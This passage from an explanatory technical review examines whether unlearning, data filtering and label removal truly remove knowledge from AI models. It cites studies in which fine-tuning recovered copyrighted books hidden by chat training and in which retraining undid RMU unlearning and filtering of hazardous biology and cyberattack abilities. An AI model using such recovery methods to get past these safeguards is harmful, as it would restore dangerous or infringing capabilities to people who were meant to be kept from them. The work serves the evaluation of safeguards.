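Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Learning a Fact Is Not Learning How to Retrieve It*, separated learning a fact from learning to respond to a request for it. They first trained two copies of a language model on the capitals of invented countries, one using only statements, such as "The capital of A is B", and the other using the same facts in five forms, including questions and commands. They then gave both copies identical training on the capitals of new countries, written only as statements.

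Both copies completed "The capital of X is" correctly for nearly all the new countries. But on the prompt "- Capital of X:", a form neither had seen in training, the first copy was right 0% of the time and the second 97.7%. Training the first copy four times as long on the new facts didn't help. Earlier practice raised accuracy to 63.9% even when it paired countries with the wrong capitals. This means that much of what the practice taught was how to answer, separate from the facts themselves.

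The failure was also easy to reverse without further training. Adding one learned direction to the first copy's internal activity just before the answer raised accuracy on the failing prompt from 0% to 92.1%. In a related experiment that included other kinds of fact, ending the request with "is" instead of a colon raised accuracy on capitals from 0.2% to 81.4%.

Jang and colleagues used sentences in which the answer closely followed the country's name, so their results don't show whether steering could recover facts that a model has tied to a whole passage, as in Allen-Zhu and Li's biographies. But both experiments show that a model can store a fact without being able to answer an ordinary request for it.

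This matters more for rare facts than for styles. The hypothetical illustrator's 2,000 pictures show the same style with many subjects, which helps the model separate the style from any one subject. A fact that appears only once, without a topic marker, is much more likely to stay tied to its original context. Removing the marker might make the fact very hard to request, though the developer couldn't rule out someone recreating the context by supplying part of the document.

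Fine-tuning can also damage the knowledge it is meant to reveal. In *Latent Knowledge as a Predictor of Fact Acquisition* (2026), researchers fine-tuned a language model to match biological terms with their identification codes. Before training, the model gave the right code for 43 terms, but during training it began to get 24 of them wrong. Terms in the fine-tuning data were 90% less likely to be lost than terms left out. A test that trains a model on some facts and tests it on others can therefore underestimate the model's original knowledge, so testers should check the model's answers throughout training as well as at the end.

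### Books that returned word for word

Testing for long exact passages avoids much of the uncertainty about styles, because a model can't produce hundreds of words of an unfamiliar novel just by imitating its author. In *Alignment Whack-a-Mole*, Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned the commercial models GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek V3.1 to write passages from plot summaries, then tested them on books that weren't in the fine-tuning data.

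The measure is the share of a book's words that fall within a matching run of at least five words, combined over 100 attempts at each passage. It excludes phrases already in the summary. Before fine-tuning, GPT-4o averaged 7.4%, and its longest match was 26 words. After fine-tuning on novels by Haruki Murakami, the three models averaged 48.5% on books by 32 other authors, and some matches were longer than 460 words.

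The models couldn't have learned the text of those other books from Murakami's novels, so the long matches must come from earlier training. Fine-tuning only made the models more likely to produce them. Deeb and Roger used the same logic when they retrained a model on some facts and tested it on unrelated ones.

The average overstates how much text the models reproduced in long passages. Fine-tuned models scored about 11% even when the team compared their outputs with unrelated books, and more than three-quarters of the matching words were in runs of five to nine words. Runs longer than 50 words made up 5.6% of the matching words, or roughly 3% of the books' text. But results varied greatly between books, and GPT-4o reproduced 68.9% of Neil Gaiman's *Coraline* in runs that long.

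Meta released Llama 3.1 405B both before and after chat training, so Liu and colleagues could compare the model at several stages of training. Before chat training, it scored as high as 92% on the tested books. Chat training reduced the scores to between 10.5% and 24.5%, and fine-tuning on Murakami's novels brought them back up to between 49.7% and 80.3%. Chat training had therefore hidden most of the text without removing it.

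The choice of fine-tuning data also mattered. In a test on *The Handmaid's Tale*, fine-tuning on Virginia Woolf's novels worked about as well as on Murakami's, but fine-tuning on machine-written stories recovered almost no long passages. Liu and colleagues conclude that the fine-tuning text has to overlap with the model's original training data. But the machine-written stories presumably also differ from novels in style and complexity, so we can't conclude from this comparison that overlap is the cause.

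These experiments didn't remove any labels. The prompts included the author's name and often the characters' names, and the models had probably seen both in the original books. One result suggests that a model can reproduce a passage without an exact request for it. For GPT-4o, 39.9% of the matching runs longer than 20 words came from a different part of the book than the summary described, often one with similar content. A summary might therefore still lead a model to reproduce a book whose title and author were missing from the training data, but a direct test would have to remove them and retrain the model.

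### Counting examples against a control

The most useful measure is how many examples and training steps a model needs to reach a chosen level of performance, compared with a control model fine-tuned the same way. The starting score isn't enough, because a model that has an ability but doesn't show it can score as badly as one that lacks it.

Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, give a way to express the amount of learning in bits. Their measure, excess description length, is

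EDL = Σ_i (ℓ_i − L)

where ℓ_i is the model's loss on training example i just before it trains on that example, and L is the finished model's average loss on new examples. The sum estimates how much information from the training examples went into the model and now helps it predict new ones.

Suppose two models start with a loss of 5 bits per example and end with a loss of 1 bit. The first reaches 1 bit after two examples, so its EDL is (5 − 1) × 2, or 8 bits. The second improves steadily over 500 examples, and its loss averages 2 bits above the final value, so its EDL is about 1,000 bits. The two models' losses match both before and after training, but the first model probably needed only to select an ability it already had.

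Other work suggests that bringing out an existing ability takes little information. *Bits That Count* reports that when a model already has an ability, a few bits from a single example can often recover a large share of its best performance. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* limits what training can add by changing only 10 to 100 randomly chosen parameters, which recovered up to half of the performance gap between the original and fully fine-tuned models. At 16 bits each, 100 parameters hold at most 1,600 bits, far fewer than a LoRA or even one artificial word. A similar limit might make a stricter test for art styles.

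A low EDL doesn't prove recovery, because some new things are easy to teach. Donoway and colleagues show that a single example can remove much of the uncertainty about a rule, and that a model's early improvement may come from learning the format of the answers. A control model would improve just as quickly in both cases.

*Binding-Specific Relearning Savings for Test-Time Continual Learning* (2026) makes this kind of comparison within one model. The researchers taught a language model some associations, let further training weaken them, and then retrained it. In all three runs, the model relearned the old associations faster than it learned matched new ones. In a follow-up, it showed no such advantage on associations for which it had first learned a wrong answer. The faster relearning therefore came from traces of the right answer, not just from earlier practice with the same subjects.

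Suppression can reduce this advantage. In *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models*, the longer fine-tuning had suppressed the grammar rules, the longer the network took to relearn them. Label removal doesn't suppress anything directly, but later training might, for example if the company trains its image model to prefer polished photographs.

To test for the illustrator's style, the company could fine-tune its model and a control model on the same pictures and count how many pictures each model needs to reach the same score. The numbers below are hypothetical.

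| Pictures the company's model needs | Pictures the control needs | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 20 | The model had kept much of the style |
| 2 | 2 | The style is easy to teach, so the test can't show what the model had kept |
| 20 | 20 | The test found no sign that the model had kept the style |
| 60 | 20 | Other training works against the style, which may or may not still be stored |

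Both models need the best available fine-tuning settings, because a poor method could make the control look less capable than it is. When Ren and colleagues left out the part of training that keeps a model's ordinary outputs unchanged, the style score of their photographs-only model fell from 0.29 to 0.14. Someone who used that weaker version as the control could have mistaken another model's success with the style for a recovered ability.

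## How label removal compares with unlearning and data filtering

Researchers can also compare ways of limiting a model's capabilities by how much retraining it takes to undo them. In experiments on language models, data filtering has generally taken more retraining to undo than unlearning. These experiments didn't include label removal, so comparing it with the other two methods relies on indirect reasoning.

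### How RMU scrambles a topic

Several of the comparisons use RMU, short for Representation Misdirection for Unlearning, a common method from 2024. RMU adjusts some of a model's weights to make the following quantity small:

‖h(x_f) − c·u‖² + α‖h(x_r) − h₀(x_r)‖²

Here h is the model's internal activity at a chosen layer, x_f is text on the unwanted topic, u is a fixed random vector and c sets its length. Text on other subjects is x_r, h₀ is the activity before unlearning, and α sets how strongly the method protects those subjects. Unlearning moves the activity on the unwanted topic towards the random vector, so later layers receive little they can use. It keeps the activity on other subjects close to its original value.

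An RMU model still has to recognise a topic to scramble only that topic, and the RMU formula doesn't directly target the weights that store the facts. Deeb and Roger point out that simple readouts find little of the unlearned knowledge in an RMU model's internal activity, but people have still extracted it with prompts.

### Retraining on some facts and testing on others

Deeb and Roger tested in 2024 whether RMU and similar methods remove knowledge or hide it. They defined removal strictly. The World Health Organization dates from 1948, and a method has removed that fact only if the resulting weights wouldn't differ predictably had the answer been 1949. In symbols,

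I(U(θ); Y) = 0

where Y is the answer, θ is the trained weights, U(θ) is the weights after unlearning, and I is mutual information, which is zero when one quantity gives no clue to the other.

They couldn't calculate this for a large model, so they estimated it by retraining. They applied unlearning to Meta's Llama 3 8B, retrained it on 628 of the facts it was supposed to have lost, and tested it on another 157. They then calculated

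recovery rate = accuracy of the unlearned model after retraining ÷ accuracy of the original model after the same retraining

Because the facts were unrelated, the retraining couldn't have taught the model the tested answers. It could have made the model better at multiple-choice questions, but the original model got the same practice. Deeb and Roger also invented people with random birth years and retrained a model that had never seen any of them. Its accuracy on the people left out of the retraining was at most 31.2%, not far above the 25% expected from guessing among four options.

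For knowledge from the original training, the recovery rate was at least 88% whether the unlearning method was RMU, training the model to predict the unwanted facts badly, or training it on wrong answers. Even when RMU was strong enough to reduce accuracy on other material to 25%, retraining brought back most of the unlearned years.

The recovery rate for invented birth years, which the team had added by fine-tuning, was still high with RMU but below 35% with the other two methods. Deeb and Roger suspect that fine-tuning stores facts more superficially, which would make them easier to remove. Label removal leaves content in the original training data, so the results for knowledge learned from that data are more relevant to label removal.

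The test could also miss remaining knowledge if a method hid each fact in a different part of the network, because retraining on some facts might not reveal the others. Deeb and Roger tried to create a similar problem by hiding the birth years of some invented people while preserving those of others. Accuracy on the hidden years fell from about 98% to 35%, and retraining quickly raised it to 83%.

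### Filtering whole documents

If the knowledge never enters the weights, retraining has to supply it. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Deep Ignorance* by training 6.9-billion-parameter language models from scratch, with and without documents on biology that someone could misuse. They measured the result with questions about related but harmless facts.

The stricter filter deleted documents with at least two terms from a list, about 8% of the documents in the main training stage. A milder version, used for the final stage, added a trained classifier that restored roughly half of the flagged documents. The filtered models performed at about chance when they had to judge each answer option separately, and they showed no clear loss on unrelated subjects.

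The team then retrained the models on the kind of text that had been filtered out. The filtered models substantially resisted up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens of this retraining, over ten times as much as the best methods applied after training withstood. One of those methods was circuit breaking, which redirects a model's internal activity on unwanted text, somewhat like RMU.

Retraining on ordinary Wikipedia articles gave even clearer evidence that circuit breaking hides knowledge. Those articles could hardly teach the specialised biology in the test, yet the circuit-breaking models quickly began to answer correctly again, while the filtered models didn't improve.

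A model can do well on a multiple-choice test without knowing the subject. Always choosing the longest answer scored 46% on the original set of biology questions. O'Brien and colleagues therefore removed questions that three other models had answered correctly from the answer options alone.

In a test with 1,000 questions, the filtered models still did well when the prompt included a passage containing the answer. Circuit breaking made the models worse at using such passages, so it complemented filtering. No defence worked when the team retrained the models and also supplied passages.

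A model trained on filtered data can use the facts in a passage the user provides, but the user has to supply each one. Label removal leaves the material in the training data, so the user may need to supply less. If a model trained on a columnist's essays without bylines, a few excerpts may be enough to elicit the style, and the model can supply the rest from its training.

The resistance was less impressive in absolute terms, since each retraining run took only about 17 hours on two data-centre chips. O'Brien and colleagues expect obtaining good training text to be the greater obstacle, because the harmless research datasets and tests they used cost more than $200,000 to create. This obstacle would be small for an art style, because a user can collect twenty of an illustrator's pictures in a few minutes.

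### Filtering words within documents

Filtering whole documents misses a medical sentence in a travel diary and deletes the non-medical parts of a medical article. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) therefore filtered individual tokens. They used medicine as a harmless test topic and tried to preserve the models' knowledge of biology, which is closely related. Their models had 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters.

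Suppose a medical journal article contains the sentence "The patient took penicillin for pneumonia and went home on Friday". The table shows how each method would treat it, with label removal added for comparison.

| Method | What the model reads | What it learns to predict |
|---|---|---|
| Document filtering | Nothing, because the filter deletes the article | Nothing |
| Loss masking | The whole sentence | Only the non-medical words |
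| Token removal | The sentence with a placeholder for each medical token | Only the non-medical words |
| Label removal | The whole sentence, without the journal's name or a topic marker | Every word, including "penicillin" and "pneumonia" |

Rathi and Radford compared how durable the methods were by retraining each model on medical papers until it predicted such papers as well as the unfiltered model did. At 1.8 billion parameters, undoing document filtering took 1.5 times as many tokens as undoing RMU. Undoing loss masking took 3 times as many, and undoing token removal took 13 times as many.

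Before retraining, the RMU model predicted medical text much worse than the filtered models. Its errors fell steeply almost as soon as retraining began, while the filtered models improved more gradually. Scores from before retraining can therefore give the wrong ranking of how well the methods resist it.

Token removal also limited what the models learned in the first place. An unfiltered model could match the largest token-removal model's performance on medical text with about 1/7,000 of the training computation. For document filtering, the figure was about 1/30. Both kinds of filtering became more effective as the models grew.

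Token removal and label removal both delete part of a document and keep the rest. But token removal deletes the content itself as well as words that might identify it, whereas label removal deletes only the identifying words. We therefore can't use the factor of 13 to estimate the effect of label removal.

Neither loss masking nor token removal trained the model to predict medical words, but loss masking let the model read them. Undoing loss masking took less than a quarter as much retraining as undoing token removal. Label removal lets the model read medical words and also trains it to predict them, so it should leave much more medical knowledge in the weights than either method.

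Token removal also depends on finding the right words. The team's classifier misclassified about 11% of tokens, and adding even a few random errors made the filtering much less effective. Removing more tokens compensated for mistakes but weakened the model on other subjects. Removing labels is simpler if they are a list of names, though a program can miss misspellings and nicknames.

If a company replaced only artists' names with a placeholder, the placeholder would become a weak label for all of their styles. Deleting the names without replacing them avoids this.

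Rathi and Radford's filtered models could still recognise medical text. A simple readout of their internal activity separated medical from non-medical words almost as well as it did for the unfiltered model, but it did worse at distinguishing neurology from infectious disease. When the team trained the models to decline medical questions, the token-removal model declined them about twice as often as the unfiltered one, and it did not refuse noticeably more questions on other subjects. Label removal may have almost the opposite result, since a model can learn the content well without learning what people call it.

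### Suppressing a topic during pretraining

*DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) added active suppression to document filtering. The researchers removed the most strongly medical documents, which made up 20% of the training text. After every 50 ordinary training steps, they took one step of gradient ascent on some of the removed documents, adjusting the weights to make the model predict them worse.

They also retrained each model on medical papers until it matched an unfiltered model's predictions. The table shows their results for models with about 1 billion parameters beside Rathi and Radford's results for models with 1.8 billion. Each column has its own baseline, so results are directly comparable only within a column.

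| Method | Rathi and Radford: tokens relative to RMU | Glarou and Jaggi: tokens relative to document filtering |
|---|---|---|
| RMU | 1 | 1.5, applied on top of filtering |
| Document filtering | 1.5 | 1 |
| Loss masking | 3 | Not tested |
| Token removal | 13 | 2.2 |
| DETER | Not tested | 20.4 |

RMU appears to rank differently in the two studies because Glarou and Jaggi applied it to a model whose training data they had already filtered. Token removal's advantage over document filtering also fell from about ninefold in one study to twofold in the other. The studies removed different amounts of text and used different models, so neither ratio is a general rule.

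DETER's advantage over filtering grew with model size, from about 3 times at 113 million parameters to 20 times at 1 billion. In the largest model, DETER caused almost no reduction in performance on general text. That model did somewhat worse on biology questions than it did with document filtering, but better than with token removal.

However, undoing document filtering took only about 100,000 tokens of retraining, roughly the length of a novel, and undoing DETER took 2.09 million, about 0.01% as many as the original training. A model could hardly learn medicine from 100,000 tokens of papers. Some of the improvement probably came from learning how medical papers are written, which the comparison doesn't account for because the unfiltered model used as the target didn't get the same retraining. Deeb and Roger's recovery rate corrects for this by retraining the original model too.

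After a longer retraining run, DETER still had an advantage on medical questions over document filtering, but no longer over token removal. DETER's ninefold advantage over token removal, measured on predicting papers, therefore doesn't mean that useful medical knowledge is nine times as hard to restore.

Another comparison shows that a worse score before retraining doesn't always mean the suppression is harder to undo. Training programs store running averages of recent weight adjustments, and DETER normally keeps separate averages for learning and suppression. Sharing the averages in a model with 224 million parameters made it much worse at predicting medical text before retraining. But undoing the suppression then took only 2.5 times as many tokens as undoing document filtering, compared with 3.4 times with separate averages. Sharing them also did far more damage to the model's performance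 on biology.

### Kimi K3.1 Pro

In October 2026, the Chinese company Moonshot AI used a form of data filtering on Kimi K3.1 Pro, a model far larger than those in the experiments. It removed material related to cyberattacks during training and planned to publish the model's weights. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports the scores on Moonshot's test of exploiting real software flaws.

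| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3, the predecessor | 33.3% |
| K3.1 Pro, trained with the cyberattack material | 90.5% |
| K3.1 Pro, as released | 81% |

Removing the material doubled the share of tasks the model failed, from 9.5% to 19%. But K3.1 Pro kept about five-sixths of the improvement over K3. A task counted as solved if the model succeeded within three attempts, which can make a difference in ability look smaller. If every task were equally hard and each attempt independent, the success rate per attempt would have fallen from about 54% to 43%.

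Moonshot built K3.1 Pro by training K3 further, according to Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog*. Maier (2026) explains in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that the company removed security-related text from an intermediate stage of training and security tasks from reinforcement learning, but kept general programming tasks. This filtering came after K3's original training, so K3.1 Pro could still draw on any security material in that training.

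The comparison therefore has at least two explanations. The model may have kept knowledge from K3's training, and better general programming skill may have helped it use that knowledge. Or general programming skill may have produced much of the hacking ability on its own. Telling these explanations apart would require training a model from scratch without the security material.

Moonshot was trying to avoid releasing open weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability", not to eliminate the ability (*Moonshot Curbs Hacking Ability In New Kimi Model*, 2026). K3.1 Pro scored below the 85.7% that Moonshot measured for DeepSeek's open model V4.1-Flash. The scores don't measure how much retraining it would take to bring K3.1 Pro back to 90.5%.

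### Abilities rebuilt from related material

Models can learn from small fragments that a document filter leaves behind. Rathi and Radford give the example of GPT-2, a 2019 OpenAI model trained on English documents, some of which contained short French quotations. The model learned enough from these quotations to show a basic ability in French when given examples in a prompt. A token filter could remove the quotations without deleting the English around them.

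O'Brien and colleagues had a language model rewrite biology papers with incorrect facts, then added these papers to the training data of filtered models, hoping to make the models harder to retrain. They found no convincing benefit, and the models often scored higher on the biology questions even though the added papers contained false facts. They suspect that the papers familiarised the models with the subject and helped them exploit patterns in the questions.

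O'Brien and colleagues propose that filtering works best for precise knowledge found in a small set of documents. It seems to work less well for tendencies such as writing toxic text, which don't require precise knowledge and can be pieced together from ordinary language. Programming skill also draws on many kinds of material, so K3.1 Pro's high score fits this idea, but its inherited training could also explain the score.

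An art style is probably closer to a skill than to a list of facts. Ren and colleagues' model, trained only on photographs, could learn painters' styles from small sets of examples. The same photographs wouldn't have helped it learn an invented person's birth year. Filtering is therefore likely to block facts more effectively than styles.

Larger models may also be better at learning from whatever a filter misses. Rathi and Radford found that filtering became more effective as models grew to 1.8 billion parameters, but they warn that this trend could reverse. K3, with 2.8 trillion parameters, is about 1,500 times as large as their largest model. Its successor's results don't establish that the trend reverses, because Moonshot filtered only the later stages of training.

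### Where label removal belongs

No study has directly measured how much retraining it takes to undo label removal, but Deeb and Roger's definition shows what label removal can and can't remove. Suppose the hypothetical company deletes the illustrator's name from all the training data, including the text encoder's. The weights would then be the same if the illustrator had a different name, so the company has completely removed the connection between the name and the pictures. But information about the style remains, because the weights would be different if the illustrator had used thin outlines instead of thick ones.

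Label removal is probably easier to undo than RMU if the model has learned the style as something separate. RMU disrupts the model's internal activity, which retraining has to repair. After label removal, retraining only has to connect a word with something the model can already produce. With a language model, a user with a few sample passages may not need any retraining. Document filtering, token removal and DETER leave much less of the content for retraining to connect a word with.

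However, an unlearned model once had a working connection between ordinary requests and the content, whereas a model trained without labels may never have formed one. Zheng and colleagues' video models come closest to a direct test. When 30% or more of the labels were missing, later training with complete captions restored less than a fifth of the lost accuracy. This shows that the damage from missing labels can be hard to repair, but deleting one artist's name would probably do much less damage, because the original captions in this test omitted information of every kind.

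Facts can be similarly hard to bring out. Allen-Zhu and Li's models could recite biographies they had seen in only one version, but fine-tuning them on questions about some of the people rarely enabled them to answer questions about the others. If removing a topic marker also leaves a model able to produce a fact only when reciting one passage, that fact could be harder to bring out than one hidden by RMU.

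The ranking therefore depends on the kind of content. The table gives the most likely result for each kind, based on the indirect evidence.

| Content | Undoing label removal | Undoing data filtering |
|---|---|---|
| An illustrator's style | A few labelled pictures, or none if a description works | Perhaps twenty pictures |
| A columnist's style | Often no retraining, only sample passages | Sample passages, which may produce a weaker imitation |
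| Facts described in many documents | Practice with some facts may bring out others | Retraining has to supply each fact |
| Facts that appear in only one passage | Possibly difficult without part of the passage | Retraining has to supply each fact |

The illustrator's style may be almost equally easy to recover after label removal or filtering, because the pictures used to reconnect the name are also enough to teach the style. The two methods differ most for unrelated facts. Learning 628 of them after filtering doesn't help with the other 157, whereas after label removal the model may already know all 785 and need only practice in answering.

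An experiment could measure this by training a model on several documents about each of 785 invented plants, with topic markers such as "alpine" or "desert" removed. The researchers would then retrain the model to answer questions that use the markers for 628 plants and test it on the other 157. The markers would have to be words the model had learned elsewhere. If the researchers instead deleted each plant's unique name, retraining on the 628 could not reveal the other 157 names, because the weights would contain no information about them. A control model trained without the documents would show how many answers came from guessing, and the researchers could run the same test on models treated with RMU or document filtering.
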